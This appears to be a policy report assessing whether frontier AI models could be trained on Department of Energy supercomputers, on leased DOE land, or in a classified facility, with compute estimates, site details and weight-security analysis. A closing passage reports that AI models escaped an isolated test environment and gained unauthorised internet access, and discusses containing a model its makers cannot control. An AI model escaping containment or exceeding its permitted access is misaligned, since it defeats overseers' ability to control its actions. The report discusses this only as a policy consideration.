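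### How much training Lux could do

Lux is the best machine to test first, because Oak Ridge sells half of its time. That half is 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 14 million GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives the peak speed of each GPU for AI training as 5 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is the speed for FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Chips don't keep up their peak speed in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of the peak, the calculation is:

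14 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.4 ≈ 1 × 10²⁶ operations

This is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer that bought the entire paid half would need about five years, the longest contract the centre offers, to match that 2025 model. It could match GPT-4 with about two and a half months of the paid time.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Operations a year | Share of Grok 4 |
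|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 20% |
| 50 per cent of peak speed | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 25% |
| 30 per cent of peak speed | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 15% |
| 17 per cent of peak speed | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| 16-bit numbers instead of FP8 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| AMD keeps half of the paid time | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| The developer also gets the Genesis Mission's half | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 40% |

The 17 per cent figure is based on V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained in FP8 in 2024. The model size, amount of training data and GPU-hours that DeepSeek published imply that its chips ran at about that share of their FP8 peak, so 40 per cent is probably generous.

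TechRadar calculates that Lux has about 504 nodes, which would supply 4.4 million node-hours if they all ran all year. The centre offers only 3.5 million, so it seems to have set aside about a fifth already, and there is no need to subtract more time for repairs.

Lux has more than enough memory to train a large model, but too few GPUs to finish a frontier run in a reasonable time. Its about 4,000 GPUs have a total of 1.1 petabytes of fast memory, while a model with a trillion weights needs roughly 16 terabytes during training, including the extra numbers that the software keeps for each weight. A single job may not get all the GPUs, because the centre runs some permanent services on the same nodes.

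### How the larger machines compare

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to how well a machine can train AI. It tests machines on 64-bit numbers, which many simulations need for accuracy, and on that test Lux ran at about a sixth of Frontier's speed. AI training can use much less precise numbers. Lux's peak is 317 petaflops at 64 bits but 20 exaflops, more than 60 times higher, in the 8-bit format FP8. Frontier's older chips don't support FP8, so its 39,424 GPUs have a lower peak for training than Lux's 4,000.

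The table below shows how long each machine would take to match the computation used to train Grok 4 if one developer had the whole machine, the job never stopped, and the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The peak speeds are AMD's published figures for the chips in Frontier and El Capitan, and an assumed 5 petaflops for each Nvidia Blackwell GPU in Equinox and Solstice, the two planned Argonne machines.

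| Machine | GPUs or similar chips | Peak speed for training | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 39,424 | 15 exaflops (16-bit) | 960 days |
| Lux | About 4,000 | 20 exaflops (FP8) | 720 days |
| El Capitan | About 44,500 | 87 exaflops (FP8) | 170 days |
| Equinox (planned) | 10,000 | 50 exaflops (FP8) | 290 days |
| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | 500 exaflops (FP8) | 29 days |

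El Capitan is the only one of the three existing machines that could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in less than a year. For that, NNSA would have to stop nearly all the weapons work on it for about six months, or for more than a year if the developer did no better than DeepSeek.

Private developers have much larger sites than the laboratories. Where chip counts are uncertain, electricity use gives a rough comparison. TOP500 (2026) lists El Capitan at 29.7 megawatts and Frontier at 24.6 in June 2026. In September, Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, or about 32 times El Capitan's power draw. LineShine, the Chinese machine that ranked first in June, draws 42 megawatts.

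These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the TOP500 gives a computer's power use and Epoch gives the capacity of a whole site. But newer AI chips do more calculations per watt, so the gap in training speed is probably wider than the gap in power.

A more direct comparison comes from Abilene, Texas. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Oracle announced that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, there on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Both companies want to sell such clusters, and their press release doesn't give the length of the run or the number of GPUs OpenAI used.

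There is no public estimate of the total computation behind the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how far the laboratories fall short. As an illustration, a developer using 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. That is three times the estimate for Grok 4, and Lux's paid half would need about 15 years to perform as many.

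### Equinox and Solstice

Solstice would be the first DOE machine as big as the Abilene cluster. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* introduced it in October 2025, along with the smaller Equinox. Construction of Equinox was to start immediately, with the machine arriving in 2026. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported that Equinox was expected in the first half of that year and that Solstice had no date.

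Neither machine was close to opening by the middle of 2026. In June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* described both as "in the planning stages" and said Equinox would go into the existing computing centre. Argonne doesn't seem to have announced a delivery since. In the meantime, DOE's researchers got access to Nvidia GPUs elsewhere, which Oracle had agreed to provide immediately.

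Lockwood also noted that nobody had at first explained who was financing Solstice or where it would be located. He thinks Equinox will be a private region of Oracle's cloud inside Argonne's building, like Lux. If so, a developer would have to ask whether Oracle's staff, as well as the laboratory's, could access its model weights.

In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities for ideas on a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its land. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre would have computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as its main partner so far. The request doesn't mention Solstice, but the size, supplier and laboratory match, so this is probably the same project or its successor.

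Argonne wants private investors to finance most of its AI supercomputing centre. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money in its first 18 months. That is about six times the Office of Science's entire computing budget for fiscal year 2024, so the laboratory could hardly pay for the centre out of its normal budget.

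The electricity supply would also have to grow. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs needs roughly 130 kilowatts, so 100,000 GPUs would need about 180 megawatts before cooling. That is about six times what El Capitan uses, but only a fifth of Colossus 2's power capacity.

The plans for who may use the machines have also changed. In 2025, the plan was for researchers to use them to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025).

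The 2026 request still describes a centre dedicated to science, engineering and medicine, perhaps used by a consortium of universities and medical centres. But it also asks which outside organisations might use, sponsor or reserve part of the capacity. Investors who put in $6 billion will want something in return, and reserved computing time is an obvious option. An AI developer could be one of those investors.

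On paper, this makes Solstice the most promising of the laboratories' machines for a frontier run. However, a request for information only gathers ideas and doesn't commit Argonne to building the centre or letting anyone reserve it. Companies had until 21 August to reply. A developer that paid for the GPUs might also prefer to put them in its own data centre.

### Training for months on a shared machine

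Even a large enough machine is of little use to a developer that can't use it long enough to finish a training run. Nearly 400 projects shared the Frontier supercomputer in 2024. Each project submits jobs to a queue, and scheduling software determines which job runs next and on which nodes. When a very large job reaches the front of the queue, the software has to leave free nodes idle until there are enough to run it.

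Oak Ridge gives very large jobs priority, but they are usually short. Its queue rules have limited even the largest jobs on Frontier to 12 hours, so a user with a longer run has to save the work and join the queue again.

A training run can be split into short jobs, since it saves checkpoints anyway, but waiting between jobs makes it take longer. A run that needed 100 days of computing would become 200 jobs of 12 hours each. If each job waited six hours in the queue, the run would take about 150 days. A developer could therefore lose its lead over a competitor because of short waits between jobs.

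Oak Ridge could change the rules to let one customer reserve the machine for months. It already lets users reserve it, and no technical barrier prevents a longer reservation. But the other projects would have to stop, including those that had won their time in national competitions and, on Lux, those of the Genesis Mission.

Frontier is fairly reliable. Abraham and colleagues' figures for 2024 imply that it was available for roughly 96 per cent of the year, offering users about 83 million of a possible 87 million node-hours. The remaining 4 per cent would matter little to a developer, but failures of single nodes could matter a lot. DOE's centres also report a "mean time to interrupt", but it covers only outages of the whole system. When one node breaks, the system stays up, but a training job using that node will usually crash.

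The risk of a crash grows with the size of the job. If each node failed once every five years on average, a job on all 9,856 nodes of Frontier would crash about every four and a half hours, and a job on all of Lux about every three and a half days. That failure rate is hypothetical, but in 2022, while engineers were still tuning Frontier, its project director said that a system of that size could be expected to run for hours, not days, between failures.

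After a crash, the run goes back to its last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often means repeating less work, but the saving itself takes time. With the best interval between checkpoints, the share of time lost is approximately:

√(2 × time to save a checkpoint ÷ average time between failures)

If saving takes two minutes, the run in the example above would lose about 12 per cent of its time on Frontier and 3 per cent on Lux, plus the time to restart. Lux has an advantage because each node has more than 24 terabytes of its own fast storage, so the nodes can save a checkpoint together very quickly.

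Private clusters also fail often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Reliability is therefore a weak argument against using the laboratories' machines. Meta did have the advantage of owning its cluster, so its engineers could replace a broken node and restart at once without waiting behind other users.

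### Language models on Frontier

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge adapted widely used training software to Frontier's AMD chips. They reached 38 per cent of the chips' peak speed when training a model with 22 billion parameters (roughly, weights), 36 per cent with 175 billion and 32 per cent with a trillion.

These are respectable results for chips that few AI developers were using at the time. They suggest software was not a serious obstacle, at least for a team that knew the machine well. The trillion-parameter test used 3,072 GPUs, at most 8 per cent of Frontier. Dash and colleagues ran it only long enough to measure the speed and did not produce a finished model.

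Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of text that a model reads, and a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Fully training a trillion-parameter model would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 32 per cent of peak speed, that would take more than nine months on all of Frontier, or ten years or more on the GPUs used for the test.

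It is also hard to maintain efficiency on more of the machine. In 2024, a team led by the University of Maryland tested its AxoNN software on about 16,000 of Frontier's GPUs and reached 1.4 exaflops, about 22 per cent of their theoretical peak. At that efficiency, a developer with the whole machine to itself would need nearly five years to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

The models that researchers did finish were much smaller. Oak Ridge used Frontier to train its FORGE models, released in 2023, on 257 billion tokens of scientific articles. The largest had 26 billion parameters, and training it took at most about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on more than two trillion tokens using LUMI, a shared supercomputer in Finland with the same type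 of GPU as Frontier. A long run can therefore work on such a machine when the model is small.

No one appears to have trained a frontier-sized model to completion on a DOE machine. The experiments are good evidence that the chips and software can handle such a run, but they were too short to show whether a centre could keep thousands of GPUs available to one customer through months of failures, repairs and competing deadlines.

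### How long a new machine takes

The laboratories could buy bigger machines, but they normally do so slowly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* counts seven flagship supercomputers at the laboratory since 2004, or about one every three years. DOE chose the next one, Discovery, through a traditional competition. It is due in 2028, about three years after the announcement and six years after Frontier.

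A developer can't wait three years to train its next model, but the delay has sensible reasons. DOE has to run a fair competition, Congress has to provide the money, and scientists need time to prepare their programs. Discovery will also use chips that AMD was still developing when DOE ordered the machine.

The Department of Energy (DOE) meant Lux to show that it could set up supercomputers faster. Its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) claimed that investing jointly with companies would cut the time needed "from years to months", and promised Lux for early 2026. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that Lux was still under construction in July 2026, with the first projects due to start in October. Lux opened in November, nearly 13 months after the announcement.

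That is late by DOE's own schedule but still much faster than Discovery, partly because Lux is small and uses chips that AMD was already selling. Lux is therefore little evidence of how quickly DOE could install 100,000 GPUs. Equinox, with a tenth of that number, had the same kind of partnership and was announced in the same week, but it has taken longer than Lux.

Private companies have built much larger clusters in less time. xAI says it built the first Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, in 122 days in 2024. It started with an existing factory building in Memphis and ran gas turbines there without air-pollution permits, which it said it didn't need. A federal laboratory would have trouble copying that approach, and its neighbours might object.

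Delays matter because AI chips quickly become outdated. By October 2026, Oracle was renting out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and planned to expand its Vera Rubin capacity to several gigawatts. If Argonne uses the Blackwell chips announced for Equinox and Solstice, both machines will be at least a generation behind the newest private clusters when they open.

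## The proposals to train frontier models at DOE sites, tested against the record

Most published proposals to train frontier models at DOE sites are for arrangement (b), private data centres on federal land. A few are for something close to (c), training in a secret government facility. Almost nobody has argued publicly for (a), buying time on an existing supercomputer such as Frontier, although most of the evidence about companies at the laboratories comes from that arrangement.

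### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it reckless to leave a technology of such military importance to start-ups with weak security. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. The core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location.

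Aschenbrenner compared this to the Manhattan Project but did not propose that DOE's existing laboratories do the training. The companies could still take part as contractors, as aircraft makers do in weapons programmes. His plan is closest to (c), but it would need a new facility far larger than any the laboratories have.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people). Congress would fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the project's supplies national priority. The recommendation gives DOE no role and leaves open where the training would happen. It is mainly a plan to help companies go faster, so it only weakly supports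 moving their work to the laboratories.

### From secure data centres to fast ones

The case for using federal land began with strained power grids and slow permitting, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) described as obstacles to new data centres. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to find sites that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. His order also required those companies to follow security standards for everything on the site, including model weights.

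The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in *Special Compute Zones* that AI companies spend too little on security because they are racing one another, and a company that paid for protection against Chinese state hackers could fall behind one that didn't. IFP therefore proposed that the government help finance power plants and speed up permits for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the companies would have to defend their models against the most capable attackers.

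The trade could work because AI companies care more about getting electricity soon than about getting it cheaply. IFP estimated that a data centre cost about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year. Leaving a chip idle for a month for lack of power therefore wastes more money than its electricity costs in a year.

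IFP listed existing standards for the companies to meet, such as the highest level of the Pentagon's security certification for contractors. It thought these were a useful start but not enough to stop the best attackers, so it wanted federal agencies to help design the data centres, screen staff, track equipment deliveries and test the defences with simulated attacks. The plan doesn't depend on DOE's sites, because the zones could also be on private land, such as at retiring coal plants.

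IFP had three complaints about Biden's order: it did too little to speed up permits, it insisted on clean energy, and its security requirements were too weak. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, revoked Biden's. The new order addressed the first two complaints by speeding up permits and supporting gas-fired power. But it has no comparable requirement to protect model weights, so its security requirements are even weaker than those IFP criticized.

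### How DOE chose its sites

DOE had already begun looking for tenants in April, when it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which listed 16 possible sites. They included Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Sandia and the Pantex nuclear weapons assembly plant in Texas, but not Livermore or Berkeley. DOE hoped to have data centres under construction by the end of 2025 and operating by the end of 2027.

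The request mentioned "secure locations" as an advantage of DOE's land, but it mainly asked companies what problems they expected in securing the data centres themselves. In its reply, *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) urged DOE to give priority to security when choosing sites and to go beyond commercial standards. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), in its 2025 reply, supported private data centres on selected DOE land as a way to compete with China.

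In July 2025, DOE chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina and a closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It passed over Los Alamos and Sandia. Of the six laboratories that matter most for training AI, only Oak Ridge is at one of the chosen sites.

Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* compares the four invitations to developers. DOE offers the land "as is, where is" and does not promise to buy anything from the developer, who has to build, run and dismantle the data centre. At Savannah River, DOE identified more than 3,100 acres but expected to lease only 250 to 450.

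The developer also has to supply most of what a data centre needs. At Idaho, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, DOE won't provide access to its internal power network, its water rights or a fibre connection.

### Paducah, Savannah River and the other sites

The largest project is outside the four chosen sites. In March 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) announced a 10-gigawatt data centre at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment site from the original list of 16. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans to build enough new generating capacity, nearly all of it gas-fired, to power the data centre. Officials and company representatives broke ground on 20 March.

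The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (July 2026) named Brookfield, an investment firm, as the developer and operator at Paducah. The privately funded project will cost more than $100 billion, and DOE expects it to create about 600 permanent jobs. NextEra Energy will build gas plants and batteries for the 1.8-gigawatt campus. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) puts the power for the computers alone at about 1.2 gigawatts.

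A week earlier, NNSA had chosen Amentum, an engineering contractor, to develop a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that gas would power it at first and nuclear reactors later. Amentum has won only the right to negotiate. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* explains that a lease still depends on permits and on safety and security reviews.

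Progress at Idaho and Oak Ridge is harder to establish. DOE expected to choose several Idaho projects by mid-December 2025, but it doesn't seem to have announced a data-centre developer at either site. According to an undated copy of DOE's *Request for Proposals* for Oak Ridge, the department had temporarily paused all its AI land offers for a review. If so, the pause did not last at Paducah or Savannah River. Erblat and Merzbach (2026) report in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* that DOE named Tennessee, but not Idaho, among three possible hosts for a nuclear campus in December 2026. That is a separate programme, so it doesn't show who will lease the land for data centres.

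| Site | Developer | Planned size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | Groundbreaking in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Partnership announced in July 2026; completion due in 2031 or 2032 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum and partners | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None known | No minimum | Applications originally due in November 2025 |
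| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None known | Not specified | Proposals originally due in December 2025 |

None of the named developers trains frontier models. Brookfield invests in property and energy, and Amentum's data-centre partner, DC BLOX, provides data centres and fibre networks to other companies. SoftBank comes closest, as OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a venture to build AI data centres. Any of the sites could still host a frontier developer, since these firms will presumably rent out the space or the computers.

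### Power and unfinished rules

RAND's 2026 study of the candidate sites, *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, compared 12 military sites with 17 DOE sites and estimated the cost of powering a 1-gigawatt data centre at 31 locations, some of them private. Nearly every federal site lacked enough existing generation for a data centre of that size. New energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data centre itself.

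No site came out best under every assumption. Sites in the south-west did well in most scenarios, and several in the north-east consistently ranked near the bottom. Federal land seems less special than its supporters suggest, because a developer that has to build its own power plant could also do so on private land. The land may still be useful if it comes with transmission lines and faster permits, as DOE says Paducah does.

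RAND also held a workshop with 14 people from government and industry. In one exercise, local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes at a federally approved data centre grew into a legal, political and security crisis. RAND recommended formal guidelines for such partnerships, including on who is responsible for security. DOE had chosen its first four sites by July 2025, so it was looking for tenants before the government had these guidelines.

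### Who would protect a private building

The published terms for Oak Ridge are the best guide to what DOE requires of a tenant. According to a summary of DOE's *Request for Proposals* and a draft lease by Sweetspot, a website that lists government contracts, the tenant must be an American company with mostly American owners, disclose its foreign connections and follow DOE's security rules. The terms restrict the data centre's future customers only if they are foreign.

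DOE said it would judge proposals mainly on the financial return to the government and the bidder's ability to pay, then on experience, and then on the project and its plan. Security is not a separate criterion, although a bidder could cover it in the plan. The draft lease makes the tenant responsible for running the data centre and lets DOE enter the premises. DOE could also end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changed.

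The ownership rules should help keep a hostile government from controlling the building, but they do much less to stop a hacker from breaking in over the internet or an employee from copying the weights. The full documents may contain stricter rules than the summaries, and the final leases may be stricter still. But no public document seems to require a tenant to protect model weights to any particular level.

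In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, a DOE official promoted the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease" because a company could also partner with the laboratory. In its answers to bidders, DOE described the deal as a real estate transaction, which seems closer to the terms of the lease. A partnership could lead to useful joint research on security, but the company would have to arrange that separately.

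DOE also wouldn't automatically approve the tenant's computers. A commercial AI cluster needs federal authorization to operate only if it has a government customer. The tenant would choose its own security standard and auditors, as it would anywhere else.

The Portsmouth site already has a private tenant with very strict security. Centrus, USEC's successor, enriches uranium there, and secrecy law and its licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require it to protect the design of its centrifuges. Centrus has these duties because of the technology, and would have them on private land too. Training an unclassified AI model on the same site would not create such duties.

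### Testing (a): time on a laboratory's machine

The record clearly supports this arrangement's premise that a laboratory can accept a company's confidential work, but not its premise that the developer would gain much security on an unclassified machine with many other users.

A supporter could argue that the present contract is not a decisive objection, because DOE can agree to better terms, such as a guaranteed block of time. Lux's size would still be a limit under those terms, since even its whole paid half would need about five years to do the computing used to train one leading model of 2025.

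A dedicated machine is the best answer to that objection. AMD invested in Lux, and Argonne wants private investors for a much larger centre, so a developer could perhaps pay for a machine at a laboratory and reserve it for months. The developer would then have enough chips and no other users on the system. But it would pay for nearly everything itself and lose the financial advantage of using a machine the government had bought.

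The laboratory's staff know how to run very large computers, and DOE's inspectors would check their work. But the staff would also be an extra group of people able to copy the weights, and DOE's audit results are not reassuring enough to outweigh that risk.

Smaller jobs are a much better fit. A developer could use a machine like Lux to adapt an existing model for chemistry or to test it with the laboratory's specialists. This work needs far fewer chips and can wait in a queue. But it could still expose the original model's weights, so the developer might reasonably prefer to bring an older model.

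### Testing (b): a private data centre on DOE land

The Paducah site would be large enough. At the power consumption of current Blackwell systems, the 1.2 gigawatts planned for its computers could run roughly 650,000 GPUs. In less than a week, one developer with all of them could match the computation used to train Grok 4. The developer would also control the queue, the repairs and the choice of staff, so most of the objections to (a) would not apply.

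Speed is a more doubtful benefit, because the record doesn't show that federal land saves time. DOE told bidders to expect six to 18 months of preparation and one or two years of construction, for a total of at most three and a half years. Brookfield's project will take about five years from selection to completion in 2031, or six if Tamborrino's date of 2032 is right. Parts of the campus may open earlier, and five years is not unusual for a project that includes new power plants. But private developers have built large clusters much faster.

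The proposals' more important premise is that a building on DOE land would inherit the security of a nuclear site. A laboratory protects its secrets with guards and fences, cleared staff, separate networks, inspectors, and criminal penalties for disclosure. Only the guards and fences have much to do with the land. A tenant might benefit from a remote location and nearby patrols, and DOE could perhaps extend its trespassing rules to the leased area. The other protections belong to the government's classified work, and the tenant would have to recreate them.

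Even the fence around a DOE site may not help protect a data centre inside it. Savannah River covers 310 square miles, and the data centre would occupy less than one. DOE would have good reason to build it far from the nuclear facilities, so that the tenant's builders, engineers and visitors didn't need access to them. At Paducah and Portsmouth, DOE is mainly cleaning up after plants that have closed. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the cleanup at Paducah is expected to last until 2065. A site's nuclear history is therefore weak evidence that it would be a safe place for model weights.

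Supporters can reply that DOE could sell or require the missing protection. DOE has previously encouraged companies with leases at Idaho to sign separate service contracts with the laboratory contractor, and such a contract might cover guards or monitoring. A lease could also require the tenant to reach a set security level, verified by government testers, before anyone trains a frontier model there. IFP proposes essentially this, and nothing in the record suggests that it couldn't work.

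But DOE would have had the most bargaining power before it chose its partners. Brookfield and SB Energy now have their projects, and a developer that rents from them may never sign anything with DOE, so the department would have to make Brookfield pass the requirements on to its customers. If the rules were expensive, those customers could choose a private site with plenty of power and no such rules. That is a reason to attach the conditions to permits or chips everywhere instead of to a few federal sites.

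Some critics oppose letting these companies use public land at all. The AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that the public has seen no clear benefit from the AI boom and that supplying data centres with power and other resources carries unresolved risks. As a second-best option, the institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress require public ownership.

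DOE answers that the developers pay for everything, including new power plants with electricity to spare for the public. That is a fair reply on cost, if the companies keep their promises, but it doesn't address the objection that DOE is using public land to help a few very large firms grow. AI Now's fallback has one security advantage over the current leases, because a public owner could decide how to protect the building without persuading a tenant.

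### Testing (c): training inside a classified facility

The premise that DOE sites would keep model weights secure has its best support here, at least against outsiders. The laboratories have a worse record with insiders, but those failures don't rule out training frontier models there, because a developer could add its own rules on who may copy the weights.

No public evidence shows that a laboratory could train a frontier model this way. Los Alamos runs an OpenAI model on Venado, but that is inference, not training. Weapons scientists need the existing classified machines, so advocates would have to ask for a new one. Amazon's classified cloud suggests that a company could help build it. The machine would need as much electricity as a private data centre of the same size, so RAND's warning about power also applies.

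Company staff with clearances could run the training, which would answer the objection that laboratory employees don't know how to build frontier models. OpenAI already has some cleared researchers. But a company can't request clearances just to protect its trade secrets. The government has to sponsor each person for work that needs classified information, so the training would have to become a government project, at least formally.

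The hardest problem comes after training, when the company has to move the weights to ordinary data centres to serve its customers. Training inside the facility would protect the unfinished model and some of the training methods, but it would not protect the finished model for long.

This problem disappears if the government is the only customer, because a model trained on nuclear secrets for weapons scientists has to stay on a classified network anyway. Arrangement (c) therefore makes much more sense for a government model than for a company's next commercial one. NNSA has shown interest in such government models. In a request for information with replies due in January 2026, it asked companies and universities about developing classified AI and how to form partnerships.

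Other critics object to the political effects of a government project. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading efforts would concentrate too much power. Supporters of (c) could answer that several developers might train in separate parts of a facility, overseen by Congress and inspectors. This would preserve some competition. But the developers would all depend on the government for access to the facility, and it could favour some firms or shut out one that had offended the administration.

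In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rival states would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI, possibly with sabotage. A secret project at a nuclear weapons laboratory would look more military than a commercial data centre, whatever its purpose, although a supporter could reasonably argue that China can already see the huge private clusters and might attack those too.

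A developer that moved its staff, code and data into a classified facility could also lose months while its competitors kept training. The delay might be worth accepting if a foreign state would otherwise steal the model and wipe out the developer's lead. If its main competitors were other American companies, the developer would probably refuse to move unless the government required all of them to move too.

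In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, which CNAS described as the first publicly known case of its kind. This gave people another reason to consider (c), because a classified network has no connection to the internet and so could contain a dangerous model as well as keep thieves out. However, no detailed public plan to move commercial training into the laboratories seems to have followed.

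Containment is a good argument for physically separate networks, but a developer can build those on its own property. A weapons laboratory would also be an odd place for a model that its makers couldn't reliably control, because nearby systems hold nuclear secrets. If advocates insisted on a network that nothing else shares, the government would have to build a new isolated data centre, which it could put almost anywhere with enough electricity.
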